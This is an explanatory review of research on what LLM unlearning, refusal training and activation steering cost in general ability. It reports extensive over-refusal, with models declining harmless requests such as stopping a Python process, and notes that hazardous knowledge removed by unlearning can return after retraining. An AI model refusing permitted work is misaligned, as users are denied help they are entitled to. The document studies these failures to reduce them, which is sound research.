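Ko and colleagues tested four methods. They used three of them, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, to make models forget 50 harmful samples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, on topics such as drug abuse, weapons and banned substances. They ran each method until a classifier found no harmful answers to this forget set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, and also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. For the fourth method, RMU, they used an already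 published model that had unlearned hazardous biology from WMDP.

They built two kinds of test. To test "adjacent" knowledge, they had a language model write harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. If a harmful text described mixing two chemicals to make a bomb, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. After filtering, 161 questions remained for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

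For "latent" knowledge, the researchers trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge gave it 10 points for a valid question that got a gibberish answer and none for an invalid question. Other valid questions got more points the worse the answer was. The researchers kept only the questions that got the full 10, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates, and any that overlapped with the forget set.

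A judge finally scored every answer from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Latent questions scoring 1 | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 |
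| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 |

Before unlearning, none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the latent ones scored 1.

The paper's two headline figures come from different methods. The 75.2% (121 of 161) is GAKL's result on adjacent questions, and the 98.7% (74 of 75) is RMU's result on latent questions.

Every latent question was chosen because the unlearned model had already answered it with gibberish during the search, so the 98.7% mostly confirms that the failures happen again. A search like this can prove that such failures exist, but it can't show how often users would encounter them in ordinary use. The adjacent figures are more informative about that, since nobody chose those questions for their results. They suggest that someone asking harmless questions near the forgotten topic would often get a useless answer.

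The latent results have two other weaknesses. The search rewarded bad answers from the unlearned model without checking how well the original had done. For the first three methods, the original model averaged only about 6 out of 10 on these questions, so some barely meet the second condition. For RMU, the latent questions were no more varied in meaning than the adjacent ones, and Ko and colleagues suspect that the search stayed close to biology. The RMU model answered badly when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, which is a real loss but hardly shows damage to unrelated subjects.

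The standard exams showed little of this. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, and rose slightly under NPOGD. MT-Bench, which requires written answers, showed more damage. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, improved under the first three methods, probably because the researchers had used its questions as the retain set.

### Why repairs opened new holes

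Ko and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the LLMU model by retraining it on the questions it now got wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score on adjacent questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10% of the answers to the forget set became harmful again. Training the model to match the original model's predictions on the same questions raised the score to 7.2, but 90% of the answers to the forget set became harmful. A new search still found holes in both repaired models. Of the newly found questions, 65.5% scored 1 after the first repair and 15.0% after the second.

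They also added the known holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers at zero. The share of adjacent questions scoring 1 fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after one round, then rose to 65.2% after the second and fell to 27.6% after the third. In every round, a new search found latent questions, at least 87% of which scored 1.

A retain set protects only what is in it, which probably explains much of this pattern. The forgetting loss still changes weights that many topics share, so if training keeps the answers to one list of questions fixed, answers to other questions change instead. The retain set also stayed at 817 questions, so adding 700 known holes meant dropping 700 of its TruthfulQA questions.

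*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation, based on models that handle images as well as text. Harmful answers contain many ordinary patterns, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", and the forgetting loss penalizes these along with the dangerous content. When the researchers asked for the same patterns on harmless topics, answer quality fell by 50% to 80%, although scores on several standard tests stayed competitive.

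Their remedy, SPAR, identifies the directions in a model's activations that mainly represent generic sentence structure and removes them before computing the forgetting loss. It also trains the model on the forget set with the content words blanked out, so that the model practices the structure without the harmful content. On one model, SPAR restored over 98% of the original answer quality, and none of the attacks tested drew out harmful content. At least some of the damage is therefore avoidable. However, the test questions used the same patterns that SPAR was built to protect, and an adaptive search like Ko and colleagues' might find weaknesses elsewhere.

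### How damage spreads from the target

The pattern of losses depends on how close other knowledge is to the target. Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured this on a larger scale in *PREUNLEARN*. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subject areas and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to unlearn each set separately, using three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

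Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity on the forget set, the passages targeted for unlearning, to an average of 5.20 times its value before unlearning across runs. Perplexity also rose to an average of 3.80 times its earlier value on other passages from the same subject area and 2.42 times on passages from different areas.

A method that forgets more will often damage more, so the raw increases don't make for a fair comparison. Su and colleagues therefore define a collateral damage ratio:

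ratio = ln(perplexity after ÷ before, on other text) / ln(perplexity after ÷ before, on the target)

A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, 1 means that the other text was damaged as much as the target, and anything above 1 means that it was damaged more. For unrelated areas, the averages above give ln 2.42 / ln 5.20 = 0.88 / 1.65, or about 0.54, so on this scale unrelated text was damaged more than half as much as the target. For the same subject area, the ratio is about 0.81. These are ratios of averages, for illustration; the researchers calculate the ratio separately for each pair of forget set and test set.

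That is close to a worst case, because gradient ascent had no retain set to preserve the model's other knowledge. With NPO and UNDIAL, perplexity on the target rose to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its old value, and it rose less elsewhere. But a 5% rise on the target is very little forgetting, so these runs don't show that either algorithm can remove much knowledge with little damage to the rest. The order of the three averages was the same for every combination of model and algorithm.

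Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge, so Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models unlearned by gradient ascent a multiple-choice test on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the target (from 61.4% to 52.1%), 3.6 in the same area and 2.9 in unrelated areas. These losses follow the same order as the perplexity increases but look much milder. Gradient ascent made the models much worse at predicting the target passages without removing most of the facts in them.

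In other experiments, too, unlearning did more damage to knowledge closer to its target. When Maini and colleagues made a model forget 10 of their invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its knowledge of the world barely changed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that performance fell more on retained examples whose internal representations were closer to those of the forget set. It proposes giving these closer examples more weight in the retain set.

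In WMDP, CUT preserved Zephyr-7B's scores in college biology and college computer science, but the model's scores fell steeply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. Li and colleagues had wanted to remove expert-level virology and keep general biology, and they concluded that CUT had removed too much. Their choice of retain set may have contributed. They had collected harmless biology and security texts, but training on these brought back the hazardous knowledge, so they used general Wikipedia articles instead. A retain set close enough to the target to protect related knowledge can also bring back what was removed.

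Some of this damage can be predicted before unlearning begins. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to estimate the collateral damage ratio from the data alone. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the best model explained about 71% of the variation in the ratio on a subject area excluded from its training data. The most useful predictors were relations between the forget set and the test set, such as how similar they were in meaning. A developer could use these predictions to reject a risky forget set or to decide which neighbors to protect.

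### Evidence that the losses can be small

CLReg, a method introduced in Tang and Khanna's *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), appears to do much better. It is based on the idea that forgetting causes damage when the model's representations of the unwanted knowledge overlap with those of its other knowledge. CLReg pulls the representation of each forget-set example toward that of a reworded or slightly altered version of the same example, and pushes it away from the representations of the retain set. It can be added to other unlearning methods, including SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO.

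After unlearning, the model scored slightly higher on eight of 13 measures of capability and alignment. The 13 included MMLU, grade-school math, programming, truthfulness and following instructions. The largest drop, 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, was on a programming test, where the model solved 68 of 164 problems instead of 74, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results compare SimNPO with and without CLReg, so they show that CLReg added little or no damage, but they don't measure any damage SimNPO had already done to the original model. The target was also easy, since the model was forgetting TOFU's fictional authors, whom it had learned about only in recent fine-tuning and whose lives are unrelated to math or programming.

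For hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the same paper does give the original model's scores, so the loss of general competence is visible. SimNPO with CLReg lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 44.0% to 26.0%, close to guessing, but it also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.2%. Nearly all of that MMLU loss came from SimNPO, which by itself lowered the score to 52.6%. RMU kept MMLU at 57.1% but removed slightly less of the hazardous knowledge, leaving WMDP accuracy at 28.2%.

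CLReg's clearest benefit came with repeated unlearning, where damage can accumulate as a developer handles a series of deletion requests. After four successive requests to forget news articles, the model trained with SimNPO alone had lost 37.1% of its score on retained knowledge, measured from the first request, compared with 3.0% for the model trained with SimNPO and CLReg. However, the model with CLReg started from a lower score, and its forgetting grew weaker with each request.

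### Fluent answers after erasure

Many unlearned models produce gibberish when a question touches the forgotten topic, and researchers have sometimes counted this in a method's favor. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on a larger model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with CUT. The model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which they took as a sign of robustness. But a student who asks a harmless question about viruses may get the same gibberish.

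*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for unlearning. A model should lack the target knowledge, keep its other abilities, resist attacks, and write coherent text even when asked about the erased topic. The paper calls this fluency requirement seamlessness.

Their method, ELM, gives training a definite goal in place of a random direction. It uses the original model to estimate how probable a text would be if a novice had written it and if an expert had, and then trains the new model toward

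P(text) × (P(text | novice) / P(text | expert))^η

where η sets the strength of the change. Words that an expert would choose become less likely and words that a novice would choose become more likely. If this works, the result is a fluent but ignorant answer, as in Model B.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* compares two unlearning methods, RMU and ELM, on Zephyr-7B. Both lowered the model's WMDP biology score to about 30%, but they also made its writing about the erased topics less fluent. The perplexity of that writing, computed by a separate model and higher for less fluent text, rose from 6.0 before unlearning to 24.8 after RMU and 10.9 after ELM. ELM did slightly more damage to general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 56.6% against RMU's 57.5%.

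Perplexity can also be misleading for another small model, Llama-3-8B. RMU damaged the model badly, lowering its MMLU score from 62.1% to 40.1%, yet the perplexity of its writing improved from 9.1 to 4.1. As with the model that kept repeating "always", low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good. ELM's perplexity on Llama-3-8B was similar to RMU's, at 4.5, but its MMLU score was 57.2%.

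ELM also worked on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the biology score from 82.7% to about 33%, while MMLU fell from 80.8% to between 78% and 79%. These results are some of the best evidence that unlearning can remove most of a model's measured hazardous knowledge with a modest loss of general performance. They do not rule out knowledge holes, since MMLU missed most of the holes in Ko and colleagues' experiments.

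Developers can end up choosing worse models if they judge unlearning without measuring fluency. Tang and Khanna varied the strength of CLReg and used a separate classifier to detect gibberish in the answers to forget-set questions. At the setting with the best overall unlearning score, the average probability that an answer was clean text was 0.59, down from 0.87 without CLReg. A gentler setting scored only slightly lower overall, and its answers were as coherent as those without CLReg. Tang and Khanna explain that a model scores well if it doesn't reproduce the forgotten answer, even if it produces gibberish instead, and they call the metric "blind to output usability". The model didn't politely decline to answer at any setting.

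### When unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearned knowledge can return after further training, sometimes after very little. Tang and Khanna found that CLReg slowed this recovery for some methods but did not prevent it. They advise against treating an unlearned model as equivalent to one that never saw the data, which is what filtering before training is meant to produce.

If a small amount of training restores far more knowledge than it could have taught, that knowledge must still have been in the weights. The repairs to the LLMU model also suggest this. After Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on harmless questions, it began giving harmful answers again. It also began answering adjacent questions well again, but this is weaker evidence because the fine-tuning used those same questions.

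A low score on the forget set can reflect suppression rather than erasure, even when the method changed the model's weights. Collateral loss doesn't prove erasure either, since a method can damage a great deal of harmless knowledge and still leave the dangerous knowledge recoverable. If a developer releases the weights of such a model, ordinary users get a weaker model, while an attacker who can retrain it may recover the dangerous knowledge.

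## What does refusal training cost in helpfulness and reasoning?

Refusal training may reduce general competence even though it aims for something like Model C, with its knowledge intact. A model trained to refuse may also decline harmless requests, reason worse on problems it still attempts, or avoid questions without openly refusing. A model can have one of these problems without the others.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

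Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three small open models on 1,000 refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary examples. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

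Lu and colleagues explain the spread by looking at what a single training step does. Suppose a step makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt x. For any other prompt x′, the effect is roughly

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its weights. If the same weights control the answers to both prompts, K is large, and a lesson about one carries over to the other.

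The researchers estimated K for small samples of prompts, using only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model will refuse. K between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes stayed high throughout training, so fine-tuning on refusals never taught the model to distinguish them. For a time, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

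A high K doesn't prove that similarity causes over-refusal, but Lu and colleagues found better evidence by reducing the similarity. Before refusal training, they trained each model to make its internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes less similar. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the lookalikes in a benchmark called OR-Bench, up from 34%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. The extra training also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, from 56% to 51%.

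Developers can also teach refusal through rewards. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the grader checks only for safety, a model that refuses every prompt gets the highest score. Kim and Kumar (*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, 2026) therefore train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and reward helpfulness on the harmless ones.

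### How XSTest and OR-Bench count refusals

XSTest contains 250 harmless, handwritten prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. It also includes harmful prompts, which help identify models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything. OR-Bench is larger, and Lu and colleagues used 1,319 of its harmless prompts, which one language model generated from toxic words and several others checked. For both benchmarks, evaluators report either the share of harmless prompts a model refuses or the share it answers (the compliance rate).

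The result depends on what counts as a refusal. Lu and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases, so an evasive answer without one would count as compliance. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) instead used a language model judge, instructed to count partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures. Kim and Kim's Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on standard refusals, complied with only 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 79% for Lu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B. The stricter judge may explain some of this gap, and the training mix may explain more, since refusals made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's examples but only about a twentieth of Lu and colleagues'.

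A high compliance rate doesn't guarantee good answers either. Lu and colleagues tested Surgical, an existing method that edits a model's activations to prevent false refusals. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on XSTest from 66% to 93%, but on ordinary instructions a judge preferred the edited model's answers to the unedited model's only 36% of the time.

### Is over-refusal lost competence?

A model that refuses to explain how to stop a Python process may still know how. We can check this by varying how often a model refuses and seeing whether its abilities change too.

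*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on R1-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers fine-tuned it on a small safety dataset and varied the number of harmless examples.

| Harmless examples in training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Average score in math and coding |
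|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 2.3% | 69.8% |
| 50 | 51.6% | 11.2% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 31.6% | 14.3% | 69.5% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 73.4% | 68.0% |

The model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones ranged from 2% to 84%, but its average score in math and coding changed by less than three points. Over-refusal here looks like a tendency to refuse that has become too strong, rather than a loss of ability in these subjects.

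Math scores don't show whether the model could still have answered the questions it refused, but an experiment on general knowledge gives some evidence. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. One version of Llama-3-8B answered 42% of trivia questions correctly, down from 63% before training. Its wrong answers also fell, from 20% to 8%, because it now refused half the questions. When it answered, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 76% before. A model that had simply forgotten facts would probably have made more mistakes, though this one may have answered only the easier questions.

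Whether the model can't help or won't makes little difference to the person who asked about Python. It matters more to the developer, who may need only a few hundred well-chosen examples to correct a tendency to refuse but would have to teach the model lost knowledge again.

### The "Safety Tax" on reasoning models

Refusal training can also make a model worse at problems it doesn't refuse. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from the general-purpose model Qwen-32B-instruct. Reasoning training had made the model better at math and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions.

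Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B to refuse, making five passes over 1,000 examples. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it declines.

They then tested reasoning on competition math (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of math problems (MATH500). They measured harmfulness as the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

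| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-instruct, which had not received the reasoning training. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. They named it the "safety tax", a form of the broader "alignment tax". They noted that they had used only fine-tuning on examples, so training with rewards might give different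 results.

The size of the loss may depend more on the training examples than on refusal itself. The model lost 31 points with DirectRefusal and only 7 with SafeChain, although both datasets had the same number of examples. DirectRefusal contains 1,000 chains of thought that stop after one sentence, so it may have taught the model to stop thinking as well as to refuse. The experiment had no control group trained on equally short thoughts with harmless answers, which would have helped separate the two effects.

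SafeChain training made another reasoning model, LIMO32B, worse at reasoning without making it safer. Its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The loss also varies widely between models. When In and colleagues applied DirectRefusal to R1-7B, its average in math and coding fell from 72.6% to 55.8%, mostly because its score on a programming test dropped from 77.4% to 31.1%. For the larger R1-32B, the average barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.7%. Huang and colleagues had trained the same 32B model on the same dataset and found a 15-point drop on GPQA. The two studies used different tests, so both results may be right, but they make it hard to give a single figure for how much refusal training reduces performance.

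### Training that protects reasoning

Later studies found ways to reduce the damage. A study by In and colleagues first asked why reasoning models answer harmful requests. The models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to, but they fulfilled them anyway. The researchers blame the training data, which is full of math and coding solutions that restate the problem and then solve it.

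Their method, AltTrain, inserts a judgment between these two steps. The model restates the request, writes one sentence on whether it is harmful and why, then either stops or reasons as usual. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples, R1-7B answered 14.3% of harmful prompts, down from 82.2%, and its average in math and coding fell only from 72.6% to 69.5%. But it also refused 31.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from none.

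With 3,000 examples, over-refusal fell to 2.4% and harmful answers fell to 10.4%. The reasoning average was 70.5%. When the researchers had varied only the number of harmless examples, reducing over-refusal had always increased harmful answers. The larger dataset reduced both, which suggests that the earlier trade-off came partly from having too few examples for the model to learn the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

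Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, protect reasoning during training itself. They define the safety tax as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

At every training step, their algorithm computes two gradients, which describe how to change the weights. One (g_s) comes from the safety examples and the other (g_r) from reasoning problems. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the algorithm replaces the safety gradient with

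g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

This method subtracts the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. It fully protects reasoning only when the update steps are very small. Larger steps can still do some harm, up to a limit that grows with the square of the step size.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, *SAVeR²* raised the average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average over five tests of general ability fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The score on one of those tests, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%. The method's gradient correction accounts for only part of the result. Removing it lowered the LiveCodeBench score by about one point and the MATH500 score by about two and a half. The method also mixes ordinary reasoning problems into the safety training, and removing those lowered the LiveCodeBench score by more than three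 points.

The safety training also raised the average rate of false refusals across three sets of harmless prompts from 4.7% to 47.7%. The rate was 22.3% when Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. A method that preserves almost all of a model's reasoning ability can therefore still leave a serious over-refusal problem.

Other researchers have tried keeping the weights that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

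### The wording of refusals

Small changes to the training examples can greatly affect over-refusal. Kim and Kim split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on different versions of 256 refusals, along with 1,024 ordinary examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

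| What the training refusals contained | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% |
| Statement only | 48% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% |
| Rationale only | 71% |
| Rationale only, naming the specific request and its risk | 80% |

Removing the stock statement and keeping only the rationale changed safety little. The share of harmful prompts answered stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The average success rate of jailbreak-style prompts, which use tricks to get around refusals, was also about the same. General ability did not differ consistently across the models, which again suggests that the stock statement mainly affects the model's disposition.

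The repeated opening seems to affect the model's responses even when its wording has nothing to do with refusing. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. It answered 55% when they used 15 different wordings of the refusal statement instead of one. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages a model to link that opening to alarming words instead of basing its response on what the request means.

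They tested this by adding the refusal statement only to training examples containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts, such as questions about photography, fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with harmless "drug" prompts stayed at 80%. Compliance with harmless "money" prompts also fell, from 60% to 42%, so the effect wasn't entirely specific to the chosen word.

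### The order of training stages

Developers also train models to admit when they don't know something. Son and colleagues found that this training interacts with safety refusals. They taught Llama-3-8B both kinds of refusal, in both orders, using the same data.

| Llama-3-8B | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 26.4% | 62.9% | 65.5% |
| Knowledge refusals first, then safety | 15.2% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
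| Safety refusals first, then knowledge | 74.8% | 46.6% | 35.3% |

With the better order, the model refused fewer harmless prompts than it had at the start, and its scores on MMLU and grade-school math (GSM8K) hardly changed. Over-refusal nearly tripled with the worse order, and both scores fell steeply. Two other models also did worse when the knowledge stage came last. However, Llama-3-8B refused more harmful prompts after the worse order, 95% of one set compared with 69% after the better order.

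Son and colleagues suggest that training on safety first broadly suppresses the model's responses. But Llama-3-8B refused only 12.4% of the harmless prompts after the safety stage alone, so that stage can't have caused the over-refusal by itself. The safety data included helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and more likely the knowledge stage undid what the model had learned from these examples. Knowledge training alone raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts to 59.6%.

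The researchers' analysis of the model's activations helps explain this spillover. When the model says "I don't know", its activations shift in much the same direction as when it says "I can't help with that". The cosine similarity between the two shifts is 0.70 to 0.79 where they align best (1 would mean identical directions). Strengthening one kind of refusal may therefore strengthen the other.

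### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar suspect that many reasoning models decide to refuse before properly considering a request, which would make their reasoning only a "rubber stamp". They tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning usually stayed safe throughout. When it did turn harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This is limited evidence for their suspicion, because a model has little to deliberate about when a prompt is plainly harmful.

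Their model, SEAR-1.5B, learns to consider the dangerous reading of a request before settling on an answer. On harmful prompts it receives two separate rewards:

reward for the reasoning = the smaller of its harm score and 0.3

reward for the answer = 1 − its harm score

The limit of 0.3 removes any incentive for extreme content. When the researchers applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, harmful reasoning kept increasing and spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Training was stable only when each reward applied to its own part of the response.

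SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answer. The measure is a quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²) / 2), which is higher than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. A model that refused every prompt would score 0.71, with perfect safety and zero compliance.

SEAR also conflicts with another safety goal, keeping harmful details out of the chain of thought. Sun and colleagues count such details as a failure even if the model then refuses, because someone who can read the reasoning could use them. SEAR is safer when the developer hides the reasoning.

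### From refusing to helping safely

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* uses o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, to show why OpenAI changed what it rewards in training. When a user asks for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 answers in full if the request is phrased as a technical calculation but refuses if the wording is more suspicious. Because o3's training focused on the user's apparent intent, the wording determined whether it gave the dangerous details.

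Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One grader scores its safety (s) and another its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

To use invented figures, suppose a full answer to the pyrotechnics question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general safety guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the guidance. A refusal can still earn a good reward if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to judge an answer by whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm.

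OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also substantially more helpful.

This approach should reduce over-refusal, but it also lets the model give evasive answers. A licensed fireworks operator who asks for specific figures and gets a list of safety standards has not received the help they wanted, though a search for refusal phrases might count the response as compliance. OpenAI's graders rate helpfulness on a four-point scale, which can detect some evasion. But the reward also credits indirect help, such as relevant alternatives, so a polite redirection can score well.

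*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the line between answering and refusing where it is, and tries to make the refusals themselves more constructive.

### Is the loss inherent in refusal?

Some researchers treat a loss of ability as unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, and notes that earlier remedies left a slight loss. AltTrain's results suggest that a large loss is avoidable. With its 1,000-example version, R1-7B lost about three points in math and coding, while R1-8B's average rose from 58.1% to 59.8%. The 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured was therefore probably due more to crude training examples than to refusal itself. A small loss may remain, and averages can hide it, as the LiveCodeBench result shows.

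Much over-refusal is also avoidable. The Python question has only one sensible reading, so refusing it is a mistake that better training examples can correct. Most of these experiments used open models much smaller than leading commercial assistants, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how often those assistants make such mistakes.

Better training can't remove every false refusal, because a fireworks operator and a bomb-maker can send the same request. If the model has no other information about them, it has to treat both alike, so any limit that stops the bomb-maker will also make the model less helpful to the fireworks operator.

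## How far can a model be steered before its abilities suffer?

Developers can adjust the strength of activation steering or switch it off at any time. Weak steering may do almost no harm, while strong steering can leave a model producing gibberish, as Model A does. How far a model can be steered before its abilities suffer depends on the model, the behavior and how the steering is applied. In tests on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, steering usually changed behavior while lowering scores on three standard exams by no more than 3 percentage points. The same settings did more damage to abilities that those exams don't cover.

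### Making a steering vector

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied a common method called Contrastive Activation Addition. It starts with a set of questions, each paired with two opposite answers. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one answer agrees with the user's stated opinion and the other disagrees. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at one layer over all N pairs:

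v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behavior in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer. Whatever the two have in common cancels out, and averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of accidental differences in wording. Software then adds αv to the activation x at that layer for each new token, giving the steered activation x′. A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it.

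The same α can be a slight nudge in one model and a violent push in another, because the typical size of the activations varies between models and between layers. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength:

η = (length of αv) / (average length of x)

At η = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

### Why a strong push breaks the model

During training, a model's later layers learn to process the kinds of activations that its earlier layers produce. Steering can give the later layers very different activations. If the steering vector is at right angles to an activation and equally long (η = 1), their sum is about 1.4 times as long as the original activation and points 45 degrees away from it.

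Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, attribute the gibberish that strong steering produces to such unfamiliar activations. They steered Llama 3 8B toward various behaviors and counted how often it chose the matching answer to multiple-choice questions. The count rose until α reached about 2, then fell as stronger steering started to break the model down.

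A badly made vector can damage a model's abilities even at moderate strength. With α = 2, vectors computed from a single pair of examples lowered the same model's MMLU score by an average of 30.7%, while vectors computed from 89 pairs raised it by 3.7%. Much of the loss with single-pair vectors therefore came from noise in the vectors rather than from the behaviors themselves.

The loss can also be sudden. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, a 2025 paper on more precise steering vectors, MMLU scores held up at strengths below 50 on the paper's own scale. They fell sharply between 50 and 150, then approached zero for every method tested. Scores near zero are well below the guessing rate, so the models had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

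The breaking point is hard to predict from a model's size. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme test that steered all 32 layers of two models with 8 billion weights. Llama-3-8B-Instruct collapsed, with its perplexity rising by about 4,600, while Aya-Expanse-8B hardly changed. Dividing the strength by √32 (about 5.7) made steering mildly helpful on the Llama model.

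### Steering within a capability budget

A developer can set a capability budget, the largest drop in general competence they will accept, and then look for the strongest steering that stays within it. Raj tried this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. The seven target behaviors were:

- sycophancy;
- refusal;
- hallucination, or making up facts;
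- corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown;
- survival instinct;
- a preference for immediate reward;
- cooperation with other AI systems.

Raj steered each behavior both up and down, which gives 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases.

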